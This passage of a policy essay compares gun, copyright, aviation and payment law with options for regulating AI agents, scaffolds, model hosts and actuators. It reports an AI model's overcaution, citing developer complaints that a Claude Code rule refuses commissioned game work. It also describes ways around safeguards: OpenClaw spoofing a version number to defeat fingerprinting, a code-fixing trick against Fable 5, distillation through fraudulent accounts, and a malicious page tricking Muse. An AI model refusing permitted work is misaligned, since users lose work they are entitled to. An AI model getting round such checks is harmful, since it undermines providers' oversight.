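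A rule about conversion parts depends on how the law defines the finished product, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) showed. The case concerned bump stocks, accessories that help someone fire a semi-automatic rifle almost as fast as a machine gun. ATF had concluded more than ten times that a rifle with a bump stock was not a machine gun. It reversed its position after a gunman using bump stocks killed 58 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, and it ordered owners to destroy or surrender them. Michael Cargill surrendered two and sued.

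The Court ruled 6–3 for Cargill. Justice Thomas reasoned that the trigger resets between shots, so each shot is a separate "function" of the trigger. He added that the rifle does not fire "automatically" because the shooter also has to keep applying pressure by hand. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, focused on the shooter, who pulls the trigger once and gets continuous fire. She thought the majority had made the law easy to evade.

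Thomas replied that Congress could have defined machine guns by their rate of fire but chose a different test. Justice Alito doubted that the Congress of 1934 would have seen any real difference between the two weapons. He still joined the majority because he thought the text was clear, and he pointed out that Congress could amend the law.

A similar rule for agents might read:

> Nobody may supply an agent without a licence. An agent is any system that carries out more than one action after a single instruction from a person. The term includes any software designed solely and exclusively to turn a model into an agent.

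The agent that sent the café its reminder would need a licence because it took three actions after one instruction. So would a chatbot that runs two web searches before answering. But a planner that waits for the user to press Enter before each action would not, even if the user pressed it twice a second without reading anything. A judge who followed Thomas would probably count the key presses, while one who followed Sotomayor might ask whether they did anything except keep the program running. Lawmakers could avoid this dispute by defining agents by their effects, such as how much money they can spend in an hour, just as Congress could have defined machine guns by their rate of fire.

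The sentence about software has a different problem, because a parts rule works well for specialised parts and scaffolds often aren't specialised. Ordinary chatbots need similar software, and programmers can build them with many agent frameworks. A framework's publisher could therefore argue that it did not design the product "solely and exclusively" for agents.

The 60-line program by Lieret and colleagues does little except run an agent, so the draft could cover this teaching example but miss a large commercial framework. Deleting "solely and exclusively" would extend the draft to the framework and to many ordinary programming tools. ATF's category of parts in one person's possession would cover even more, because a programmer with a downloaded model and a command line already has nearly everything needed to run an agent.

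### Treating a kit as the finished product

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires gun makers and dealers to get licences, keep sales records, run background checks and mark guns with serial numbers. Its definition of a firearm includes a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. Some companies sold gun kits without following these rules, on the theory that a box of parts is not a firearm. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), police submitted about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" for federal tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

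In 2022, ATF issued a rule that applied the Act to some kits. The agency would decide whether a buyer could "readily" complete a kit by considering the time, ease, expertise and equipment required, and whether other necessary parts were available. Manufacturers and hobbyists sued before the rule took effect, arguing that the Act could never cover a kit.

The Court rejected that argument 7–2. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that people often use a word such as "weapon" for an unfinished object if its purpose is clear. The Act also expressly covers starter guns, which need some work before they can fire a bullet. One kit in the case contained every necessary part, and a buyer could finish it in about 20 minutes with common tools. The Court accepted that other kits may be too incomplete to count and left them for later cases. ATF's rule excludes raw materials that nobody could yet recognise as part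 of a gun.

A test of degree like this is harder to evade than the machine-gun definition, because a seller cannot escape it by leaving one easy step to the customer. But it depends on a wide gap between raw materials and a nearly finished product. That gap usually exists for physical objects, since turning a block of metal into a working part takes skill and machinery. Turning a model into an agent takes much less, since a user can copy a 60-line scaffold in minutes or ask a strong model to write one. Under ATF's factors, almost any capable model with published weights is "readily" convertible into an agent, including one that its owner uses only to summarise documents.

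The Gun Control Act also relies on serial numbers. A regulator could require framework publishers to put an identifying mark in their code, but anyone could delete it once and share unmarked copies. People remove serial numbers from guns too, but they have to do it separately for each gun.

The kit approach would suit cases where a vendor sells a model, a scaffold and connections to email and payment services as one package that lacks only the customer's passwords. The vendor might call these "components" to avoid a rule about agents. A court could reasonably treat the package as an agent, because its purpose is clear and adding the passwords takes a minute. The vendor also has customers and sales records, unlike a stranger who uploads free code.

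### Restricting products that are too easy to convert

California's AB 1127 restricts the base product. Since 1 July 2026, the state's *Penal Code section 27595* has barred licensed dealers from selling "machinegun-convertible" pistols. *§ 16885* (2025) of the code defines these as semi-automatic pistols of a particular design that someone can readily convert "by hand or with common household tools". A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1,000, and a second can bring a fine of up to $5,000 and the loss of the dealer's licence.

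The converters were already illegal. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1127* (2025), notes that the bill's definition of a converter includes 3D-printed ones. When people can make a part at home, banning its sale has limited effect, so it makes some sense to restrict the product it fits. Lawmakers have a similar reason to consider regulating models as well as scaffolds.

AB 1127 took effect despite several challenges. Gun-rights groups sued and then dropped their case, according to the office of the law's author, Assemblymember Gabriel (2026). The US Justice Department also sued, Zimmermann reported on 1 July (2026, *DOJ launches lawsuit over California's Glock ban after warning*). The department argues that the law unconstitutionally bans arms in common use for lawful purposes (Reason, 2026, *The DOJ challenges Virginia's 'assault firearm' law and California's Glock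 ban*). A judge denied the department's motion to halt the law that month (Edwards, 2026, *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion*).

A federal judge temporarily blocked a similar Connecticut law (Dwyer, 2026, *Judge pauses CT ban on sale of 'convertible pistols'*). Judge Kari Dooley objected that the state could not explain why a pistol made on 30 September needed no regulation but an identical one made 24 hours later did (quoted in Hutchison, 2026, *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho*).

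The constitutional right to bear arms does not apply to AI models, but both objections have parallels in AI regulation. Most people who use a capable model will never build a dangerous agent with it, just as most pistol owners never install a converter. The EU AI Act has a similar cut-off date, largely exempting high-risk agents already on sale in December 2027. Such exemptions spare existing businesses a sudden expense but are hard to justify by differences in risk.

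AB 1127 depends on a limited number of manufacturers being able to sell a different design. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so a similar rule for them would be practical, but a different design is harder to find. Even Bengio's Scientist AI could help a scaffold choose actions. A law against any model that people can readily convert into an agent would therefore ban nearly every good general-purpose model. A narrower rule might cover models that become very good at hacking when testers add an ordinary scaffold. A developer can measure that and keep the weights private if the result is alarming.

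Another part of AB 1127 may be more useful. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill requires gun companies to have "reasonable controls" to prevent people from installing and using converters. In a civil case, the court presumes a company failed in this duty if it created a reasonably foreseeable risk of the harm and could have adopted controls that would have prevented or substantially reduced it. The company then has to prove that its controls were reasonable.

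Suppose the bookkeeping firm's client sued the publisher of the agent framework under a rule like this. The client would point out that agents sometimes delete the wrong files and that a safer default would have cost only $50 a year. The publisher would then have to show what it had done to prevent such accidents. This seems fair for a company, which should have test records and a reason for its default settings, but a volunteer might not be able to afford a lawyer to present a defense.

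### Making whoever completes the assembly responsible

EU machinery law uses the term "partly completed machinery" for products that someone else must finish. A typical example is an industrial robot arm sold without a tool on the end. The supplier provides assembly instructions and a declaration of which safety requirements the arm meets. Whoever builds the arm into a working machine must then assess the whole machine and take responsibility for it as the manufacturer. The EU AI Act treats the integrator of a high-risk agent in much the same way.

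Aviation law adds a check by an outside regulator. Williams and colleagues explain that an aircraft needs a type certificate before commercial use in the US or EU, and that a company that wants to modify a certified aircraft must get a supplemental type certificate. For example, a company that adds winglets to save fuel has to test and document how they affect the aircraft's performance and safety. The regulator approves both the new part and its effect on the whole aircraft. Minor changes need less scrutiny, while a fundamental redesign of the flight-control software may require a new type certificate.

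Medicine regulators also distinguish between small and large changes. In the EU and UK, a manufacturer can make a minor change to an approved drug by notifying the regulator, but needs permission before making one that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. A company selling a generic copy has to show that the copy is equivalent to the original. In the US, this includes having the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength.

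Williams and colleagues suggest that a developer who modifies a model could similarly have to show that it still meets the original's safety benchmarks, and seek fresh approval for major modifications. But that requires an original approval, and neither the EU nor the US approves general-purpose models before release. Equivalence is also an awkward standard for a scaffold, because people add one to make a model do things it could not do before. The test for modified aircraft, whether the whole aircraft is still safe, is more suitable.

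Regulating each combination of model and agent framework could also take a lot of work. Ten models and 20 frameworks make 200 combinations, and each new model adds another 20. OpenClaw's developers released more than 100 updates in about five months, so a regulator would have to treat most updates as minor to keep up.

Aviation rules also work because governments register aircraft and their owners, and inspectors can find them. The integrator that sells the hiring agent is nearly as easy to find, since its name is on the product. But someone who connects downloaded weights to a scaffold at home hasn't registered anything, and may be the only person who knows the agent exists. This approach therefore works well for agents that companies sell but poorly for those people build for themselves.

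Responsibility for the finished product need not fall only on whoever assembles it. The appendix to Williams and colleagues' paper also describes duties on chemical and food suppliers, who may never meet the people who finally use their products:

- Under EU rules on explosives precursors, sellers of certain chemicals must check that buyers have a legitimate purpose, and must report suspicious transactions.
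- US makers of food additives must give manufacturers adequate directions for using them safely.
- EU food businesses must be able to identify who supplied a product and whom they supplied it to.

Directions for safe use would transfer easily to models and frameworks, and even a volunteer could write them. Buyer checks would work for a company that sells access to a model, but not for free weights, which have no buyer. Williams and colleagues suggest that people who modify models could keep a record of the original and of their changes. The record would take little effort to keep, and after an accident it would help an investigator find other products with the same fault.

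### The ban on tools for bypassing digital locks

Copyright law has the closest precedent for software. Section 1201 of the US copyright statute restricts tools that get around technical protections, such as the encryption on a DVD. It was the law behind *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, in which an appeals court rejected a free-speech challenge. For tools that defeat controls on access to copyrighted works, the ban applies if any one of three conditions is met:

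- Somebody designed or produced the tool primarily to bypass the protection.
- The tool has only limited commercially significant use apart from bypassing it.
- The supplier markets the tool for that purpose, or knowingly works with somebody who does.

This test depends on what the program is for, so rewriting the program does not avoid it. The machine-gun definition instead depends on how a device works, so it did not cover the bump stock.

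Broad wording can also cover harmless products, so courts have set limits. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), Chamberlain, which made garage-door openers, sued Skylink for selling a universal remote that worked with them. An appeals court ruled for Skylink because owners were entitled to open their own garages and doing so had nothing to do with copyright infringement.

Applied to agents, a similar ban might read:

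> Nobody may offer software if its main purpose is to bypass an agent's safety controls, if it has little other commercial use, or if the supplier markets it for bypassing them. Safety controls include approval steps, spending limits and restrictions on file access.

| Software | Does the draft cover it? | Is this a good result? |
|---|---|---|
| A patch that removes a commercial agent's approval step | Yes | Usually |
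| A 60-line scaffold written without an approval step | No, because it has no control to bypass | No, if the aim is to prevent unrestricted agents |
| A copy of an agent framework that leaves out the original's spending limit | Probably not, because people use it mainly as an assistant | No |
| The old Unix program `yes`, which supplies endless confirmations | No, unless somebody markets it for approving an agent's actions | Yes |
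| A researcher's tool for testing whether approval steps can withstand attack | Yes | No |

The researcher needs an exemption like the one in the copyright statute for some kinds of security testing. The 60-line scaffold is harder to cover without returning to a general rule about agent software. The marketing condition would probably be the most useful in practice, because a seller of bypass tools has to tell customers what the tools do, and a regulator can read the same advertisement. But a person who wants an unrestricted agent for private use does not need to buy anything.

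The draft also leaves out who may authorise the removal of a control. A copyright owner who puts a lock on a film can decide who may open it. The owner of the bookkeeping firm controls the firm's computer and may have good reasons to switch off an approval step, such as running a harmless job overnight, but the clients whose records the step protects have no say. If the firm can authorise the bypass, the rule does little to protect the clients. If it can't, the rule stops people from changing software on their own machines.

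A lawmaker could list a few controls that even the deployer may not remove, perhaps only for agents that handle other people's money or records. Authority is simpler to settle when a developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can set the conditions of access and cut off customers who get around them.

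## Access terms set by model providers

A company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it can decide who uses the model, how much, and with what software. An agent sends the company a new request in each round of its loop, and the company can refuse any of these requests. The company's terms bind customers who accept them, without a legislature having to define "agent" first.

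### How a host can limit agents

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid customers from using its services "through automated or non-human means" unless they have an API key or Anthropic explicitly allows it. An API key is a password that lets a program call the model, and Anthropic charges for each call. Ordinary subscribers pay a flat monthly price and log in through Anthropic's apps. Anthropic therefore only has to determine which kind of login a customer's software is using, not whether the software is an agent.

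A host can also give some customers more access than others. In October 2026, Anthropic dropped a five-hour usage cap for verified subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, while newer accounts could remain under it, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Usage caps mostly affect agents. A person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, but a coding agent can generate thousands of requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*.

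Hosts can also try to recognise particular scaffolds. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had introduced "client fingerprinting", which identifies a program by features of its requests, to keep out scaffolds other than its own. Fingerprinting is unreliable when it relies on what the program reports about itself. For example, with one type of login, OpenClaw's requests carry a Claude Code version number, which Anthropic checks before allowing access to newer models. If Anthropic rejects the number as too old, OpenClaw retries with the number given in the rejection, according to OpenClaw's documentation page *Anthropic*.

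Finally, the host can cancel a key or suspend an account. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce its login rules without prior notice.

### What the host can see

In the café example, the scaffold sends the model the owner's instruction, the list of tools, the details of invoice 1042 and the full text of the reminder, so the host receives all of them. The host also knows which account is paying. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) adds that hosts can observe how customers create accounts, whether they hide behind relay servers, and what patterns their requests follow. Stout concludes that governments should police access to models and leave published weights alone.

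But the host cannot see whether the email arrived or whether the owner read the draft first. If the model outputs a command to run a file called `cleanup.sh` on the user's computer, the host may learn the file's name but not its contents. A scaffold can also divide a job among several hosts, so that none sees the whole plan. When an integrator sells the agent, the host may know only the integrator. For example, all the hiring agent's requests use the integrator's key, and the hotel chain appears only in the text of those requests.

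The host must also keep the text long enough to examine it. Some organisations use Claude Code under an agreement that Anthropic retains none of their data. For Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, Anthropic required data to be kept for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. It acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this had "real costs for us with customers".

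A host that keeps everything can still miss abuse spread across many accounts. Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A busy person could produce the average of about 670 exchanges per account in a week or two. A cap on each account would therefore have done little, and Anthropic had to work out which accounts belonged together. Stout argues from this case that hosts should be responsible for preventing such abuse, but it also shows how much a determined customer can do before the host stops it.

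### How Google and Anthropic cut off OpenClaw

In February 2026, Google restricted customers who had used subscriptions costing up to $250 a month to connect OpenClaw to Google's coding platform, Antigravity. A Google DeepMind engineer, Varun Mohan, complained of "malicious usage", but the harm he described was worse service for other customers. Some users said they had lost their whole Google accounts, although Google told VentureBeat that it had cut off only Antigravity. In a post on Google's forum, *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, one customer described waiting three weeks to learn that Google would not restore access. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Google later promised clear steps for restoring accounts but kept the ban on using an Antigravity login with outside tools.

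Anthropic followed on 4 April (5 April in some reports), when its subscriptions stopped covering OpenClaw. It planned to extend the rule to all outside scaffolds. Customers could still connect OpenClaw with an API key or buy extra usage, and Anthropic offered them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription.

Anthropic said it cut Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw because of capacity. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), one OpenClaw agent running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of model calls, while Anthropic's most expensive individual plan cost $200 a month.

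OpenClaw also made poor use of caching, in which the host stores text it has already processed and charges less to reuse it. Caching matters because a scaffold resends its growing history with every call. Suppose a task takes 100 rounds and each adds 1,000 tokens. The scaffold sends 5.05 million tokens in total, but only 100,000 of them are new. At the prices OpenClaw lists for Claude Opus 5.5, and ignoring the cost of the model's output:

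```
without caching:  5.05 million × $4 per million     = $20.20
with caching:     0.10 million × $5 per million
                + 4.95 million × $0.20 per million  = $1.49
```

The same task costs almost 14 times as much without caching. The Decoder reports in *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) that Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, contributed improvements to OpenClaw's caching, which suggests that the cost problem was real.

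The restrictions may have had more than one motive. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had joined OpenAI seven weeks earlier, and he accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's features and then shutting out open source. Neither company cited safety as a reason for its restrictions, although OpenClaw's security record would have made that case easy to argue.

In May, Anthropic announced that subscriptions would cover outside scaffolds again, through a separate monthly credit. VentureBeat (2026) reported that the credit would be $20 to $200, depending on the plan, and that customers would spend it at API prices and lose whatever they did not use. Many customers saw this as a cut, because some automated uses of Anthropic's own software, which subscriptions still covered, would also have moved to the credit.

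The credit never took effect, because Anthropic paused it on 15 June, the day it was due to start. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, outside apps still draw on ordinary subscription limits. In practice, billing seems to depend on how the app connects. OpenClaw users can stay within their subscriptions by running it through Claude Code, but a customer who logged in through another scaffold, Pi, reported in July that Anthropic charged per token (Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026)). In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to some plans without changing the subscription rules.

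The episode shows that a host can change the terms for thousands of agents with one announcement. A government that wanted to regulate the people running those agents directly would first have to find them. But people can still get around a host's terms, as the workaround through Claude Code continued to work.

Customers could also switch to a competitor. OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free Codex use, and OpenClaw accepts subscriptions from OpenAI and several Chinese companies. The evidence that many people left is mostly angry posts, but The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) suggests that fear of losing customers before a stock-market listing contributed to the June reversal. A host that restricted agents for safety reasons would also risk losing customers.

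### What usage policies require of agents

Model providers' usage policies mostly apply the same prohibitions to agents as to chatbots. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has additional guidelines for agentic use, but its universal prohibitions cover every customer and use. Providers differ more in when they require a person to be involved and in how they treat scaffolds built by other developers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
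|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes decisions | Human oversight for legal, financial, employment and similar uses, if the output is consumer-facing | Its October 2025 policy bars automating them in sensitive areas without human review | Its December 2024 policy bars automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in high-risk fields without human supervision |
| Subscription login in an outside scaffold | Developers may not route users' requests through it, but users may log in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code | OpenClaw lists Codex subscriptions as a supported option | Not allowed for Antigravity |

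OpenAI's and Google's wording would probably prohibit the hiring agent from rejecting applicants without human review. Anthropic's is less clear because in 2025 the company limited its oversight requirement to consumer-facing output. An agent that ranks applicants for the hotel chain's recruiters might not need a person to check its output, while one that emails the applicants might. In either case, the host can't easily tell whether a recruiter really checked the output.

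Anthropic's consumer terms also make the user responsible for all "Actions" the service takes. They limit Anthropic's liability to $100 or six months of fees, whichever is higher. If a bookkeeper on a $20-a-month plan lost records worth $100,000, Anthropic would owe at most $120, unless the law overrides the terms.

### Stronger models for vetted customers

A host can also offer the same model with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards, while selected customers got Mythos 5 with some of them lifted (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Security researchers need to find software flaws before criminals do, so vetting them makes more sense than refusing everyone.

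Providers can also check individual requests. If safeguards against hacking in Claude Sonnet 5.5 block a request from OpenClaw, a weaker model can answer instead, at least for customers who use an API key.

A host that vets customers for one purpose may still be unable to check other facts about them. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone worldwide because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

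According to Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose in the dispute, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same minor flaws, and that probably no company could make a model perfectly resistant to such tricks.

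Selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the government lifted the controls four days later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the US has no set process for approving such models.

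An order based on nationality is particularly hard to apply to agents. Greenberg Traurig warns that companies may have to control indirect access through internal tools and autonomous agents, as well as access through personal logins. If an agent runs overnight for an office with staff from several countries, someone has to decide whose nationality determines the agent's access.

A developer can also delay a new model for everyone, vetted or not. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Dario Amodei's November essay revealed a training delay at Anthropic. Amodei describes the company's voluntary actions as first steps towards following the law he proposes, and hopes to formalise them over time.

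### Private terms as a form of regulation

Private terms can change much faster than laws. After AI models became good at cryptography, Anthropic extended its policy and safeguards to cover new ways of breaking widely used codes. A legislature might need a year just to agree on the definitions for such a rule. Hosts can also write rules for individual products and withdraw them if they work badly.

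Rules made quickly can be crude, though. In *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026), developers complain that a rule against recreating games has no exemption for work commissioned by clients.

The provider's self-interest is a more serious problem. Anthropic sells Claude Code, which competes with the scaffolds that Anthropic restricts, and its consumer terms forbid customers to use the service to develop competing products. A rule that protects the provider's servers may therefore also protect its market share, and outsiders will struggle to tell which purpose mattered more.

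Customers also have little recourse. Anthropic's terms point suspended users to an appeals page, but the company decides the appeal. Courts provide a limited check. A US judge has allowed some claims about Anthropic's promise of "5x or 20x more usage" on its Max plans to proceed, according to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026). That may help customers who received less than they paid for, but courts are too slow to help a small firm whose agent stops working overnight.

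None of these terms bind someone who runs downloaded weights, and abilities can pass from hosted models to published ones. In July 2026, a White House adviser alleged that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by training it on many answers from Anthropic's Fable. If that is true, a failure to control access to Fable helped create a model that anyone can now run without accepting Anthropic's terms.

### If the law made access terms compulsory

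The main benefit of compulsory terms would be to stop customers from escaping a safety rule by switching to a laxer host in the same country. A host could then monitor agents more closely without losing business to a domestic rival. Customers could still use foreign hosts or models with published weights, so the benefit would be greatest for abilities that only a few hosted models have.

The law should cover safety and leave prices to the hosts, which need to be able to charge more for an agent that uses $5,000 of computing power a day. But a host that blocks an outside scaffold as unsafe should have to show that its own scaffold passes the same test. Otherwise, hosts could use a safety law as an excuse to shut out competitors.

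Compulsory terms would also need a fair procedure. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In an emergency, a regulator could order an immediate suspension, then give reasons within a few days and allow an independent appeal. Google's suspended customers would have benefited from similar rights to reasons and an appeal.

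Lawmakers have a good reason to keep duties on hosts even when an integrator has the main duty. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes a mathematical model of a developer and a company that builds on its work. In the model, a weak safety rule for the second company alone could make the product less safe, because the developer might cut its own efforts by more than the other company added. Well-chosen rules for both could make the product safer, since each company would know that the other had to contribute. The result is theoretical and doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

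Identity checks are the hardest part to get right. Checking everyone who uses an AI assistant would be expensive and intrusive, and it would do little about the café's invoice reminder. Mandatory checks make more sense for access to unusually dangerous abilities, such as hacking with the safeguards lifted. For other customers, a host could have a duty to look for linked accounts, investigate signs of serious abuse, and keep the relevant records for a limited time.

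## Controls on payments, accounts, code execution and machines

An agent needs a bank account to pay for things, logins for most websites, a computer to run code, and a machine to move physical objects. Rules for these actuators can apply whichever model and scaffold the agent uses, even when someone runs downloaded weights at home and has accepted no provider's terms.

Identifiable firms run many actuators, and governments already regulate some of those firms closely. Banks, for example, had to identify their customers and refund certain fraudulent payments long before language models could use payment cards. An IEEE Spectrum article, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, argues that law should focus on what people do with AI. Rules for actuators are one way to do that, and they avoid a problem with certifying AI systems in advance. An article in Fortune (2026) points out that nobody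 can predict what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when regulators certified the system, but a bank can cap payments without having to predict this.

Many Chinese experts think such limits also address some fears about runaway agents, because people can still impose hard constraints through computing quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms, according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. These limits address the fears only if someone sets them and the agent can't get around them.

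Rules for actuators can also apply very widely. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* discusses the thesis that regulating use may sound friendlier to markets but often covers far more than regulating models. A rule for the most capable models might bind ten companies, while a rule for payments binds every bank and shop, and most of their customers are people buying things for themselves.

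### Consumer agents with real accounts

Agents with access to people's accounts became a mass-market product in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that people downloaded Muse more than 730,000 times within five days. By 18 September it had overtaken ChatGPT as the most popular free app on Apple's App Store.

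OpenAI's equivalent is a set of personal agents called Dots, which keep working after the user closes the app. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to subscribers on its Plus plan worldwide. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. To do this, the Dot must know what the user bought and be able to contact the shop on the user's behalf.

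Meta has built some of these controls into its agent, Muse. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's agent runs on its own isolated computer in Meta's cloud, and nothing it does reaches the internet until a separate agent, Sentinel, approves it. Passwords and payment details sit in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. A malicious web page therefore can't trick Muse into revealing a password, although it might trick Muse into using one. Meta can in theory read the data in users' agents, but Deutscher reports that it is testing a version that would prevent this.

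### One purchase from request to bank

Suppose a customer wants hiking boots in size 41 for no more than €150, and asks an agent to buy them overnight. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025 with support from companies including Mastercard and PayPal, is one scheme for this. In its original version, the purchase would go roughly as follows:

1. The customer signs an "intent mandate", a digital document that describes the purchase and its limits. The signature lets the shop or the bank check later that nobody has altered the document.
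2. The agent finds boots for €140. The shop signs a list of the goods, the price and the delivery terms, which commits it to the offer.
3. The agent asks the customer's digital wallet to pay. The wallet returns a token, a substitute number that stands for the card, so the agent and the shop never handle the real card number.
4. The shop's payment company sends the charge to the card network. An accompanying record discloses that an agent made the purchase and that the customer was not present.
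5. The bank that issued the card approves the charge, rejects it, or asks the customer to confirm.

The mandate is most useful when the agent makes an error that shows up in the price. If a fake review persuades the agent to buy €400 boots, the wallet or the bank can compare the price with the signed limit and refuse the payment if it is over. But if the agent buys the right boots in the wrong size, the payment goes through, because every signature is valid and a bank can't easily check whether the boots will fit.

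Commercial agents already use parts of this design. Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe, which creates a card number that works only once, so a thief who copies it afterwards cannot use it (TechRepublic, *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*). Link also offers purchase protection for agents, including free returns, according to SiliconANGLE. In the US, customers approve a Dot's purchases through OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

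### Who bears an unauthorised charge

These schemes produce evidence about what the customer allowed, but payment law largely determines who loses the money. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer can bear up to €50 of the loss if somebody used a lost or stolen card, and all of it if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A payment is authorised if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank.

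In the US, a credit-card customer is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised use. For a lost or stolen debit card, the limit is $50 if the customer reports it within two business days and $500 after that, but a customer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose more. The official commentary on the debit rules is awkward for users of agents, because a customer who gives a card to somebody, such as a relative, is liable even if that person spends more than the customer allowed, until the customer tells the bank to stop the payments.

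| What went wrong | EU consumer | US consumer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays within its limit but buys the wrong size | The payment is authorised, but the customer can usually return goods bought online within 14 days | The payment is authorised, and a return depends on the shop |
| The agent has the card details and ignores the customer's limit | Unclear; the bank may argue that the customer consented or was grossly negligent | Probably the customer's loss, at least with a debit card |
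| A thief steals the card details and uses them | The bank refunds the customer, apart from up to €50 in some cases | The bank refunds the customer, apart from the limits above |

The second row matters most for agents, and a signed mandate would help the customer there. It would show the bank that the customer agreed to €150 and no more. Without it, the bank sees only a correct card number and perhaps a correct password.

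EU law raises another problem for overnight purchases. For most online payments, the bank must check two proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and link the approval to a particular amount and payee. A customer who signs a mandate before going to bed hasn't approved an amount or a payee, because the agent hasn't picked a shop yet. The rules have exemptions, such as for some small payments, but lawmakers wrote them before software could make such choices. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a replacement for the directive that contains these rules.

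Businesses often get less protection than consumers. The American debit rules cover only consumers' accounts, and EU law lets a bank and a business customer agree to weaker refund rights. The bookkeeping firm would need to read its contract with the bank before giving an agent a card.

### Is the user's permission enough?

A website can also decide whether to deal with agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent, the Assistant, that users can have find and buy products inside their Amazon accounts. Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that it did not allow this. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's requests, which would have let Amazon recognise and block them, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

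Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and on a similar California law. In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put her order on hold about a week later.

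Amazon had a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same appeals court held that a site could shut out another company even though users had voluntarily given that company their passwords (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). At the hearing in Amazon's case, Judge Eric Tung suggested that a Comet user might similarly be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers (Stockopedia).

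On 4 August the court ruled for Perplexity, largely because of how the Assistant works. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, whereas Power Ventures' own systems had sent messages through Facebook. The court concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon, and that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals.

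Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that the court assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win under the two hacking laws and left open claims based on contract or negligence. The court also noted that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer contacts the website directly, might be treated differently.

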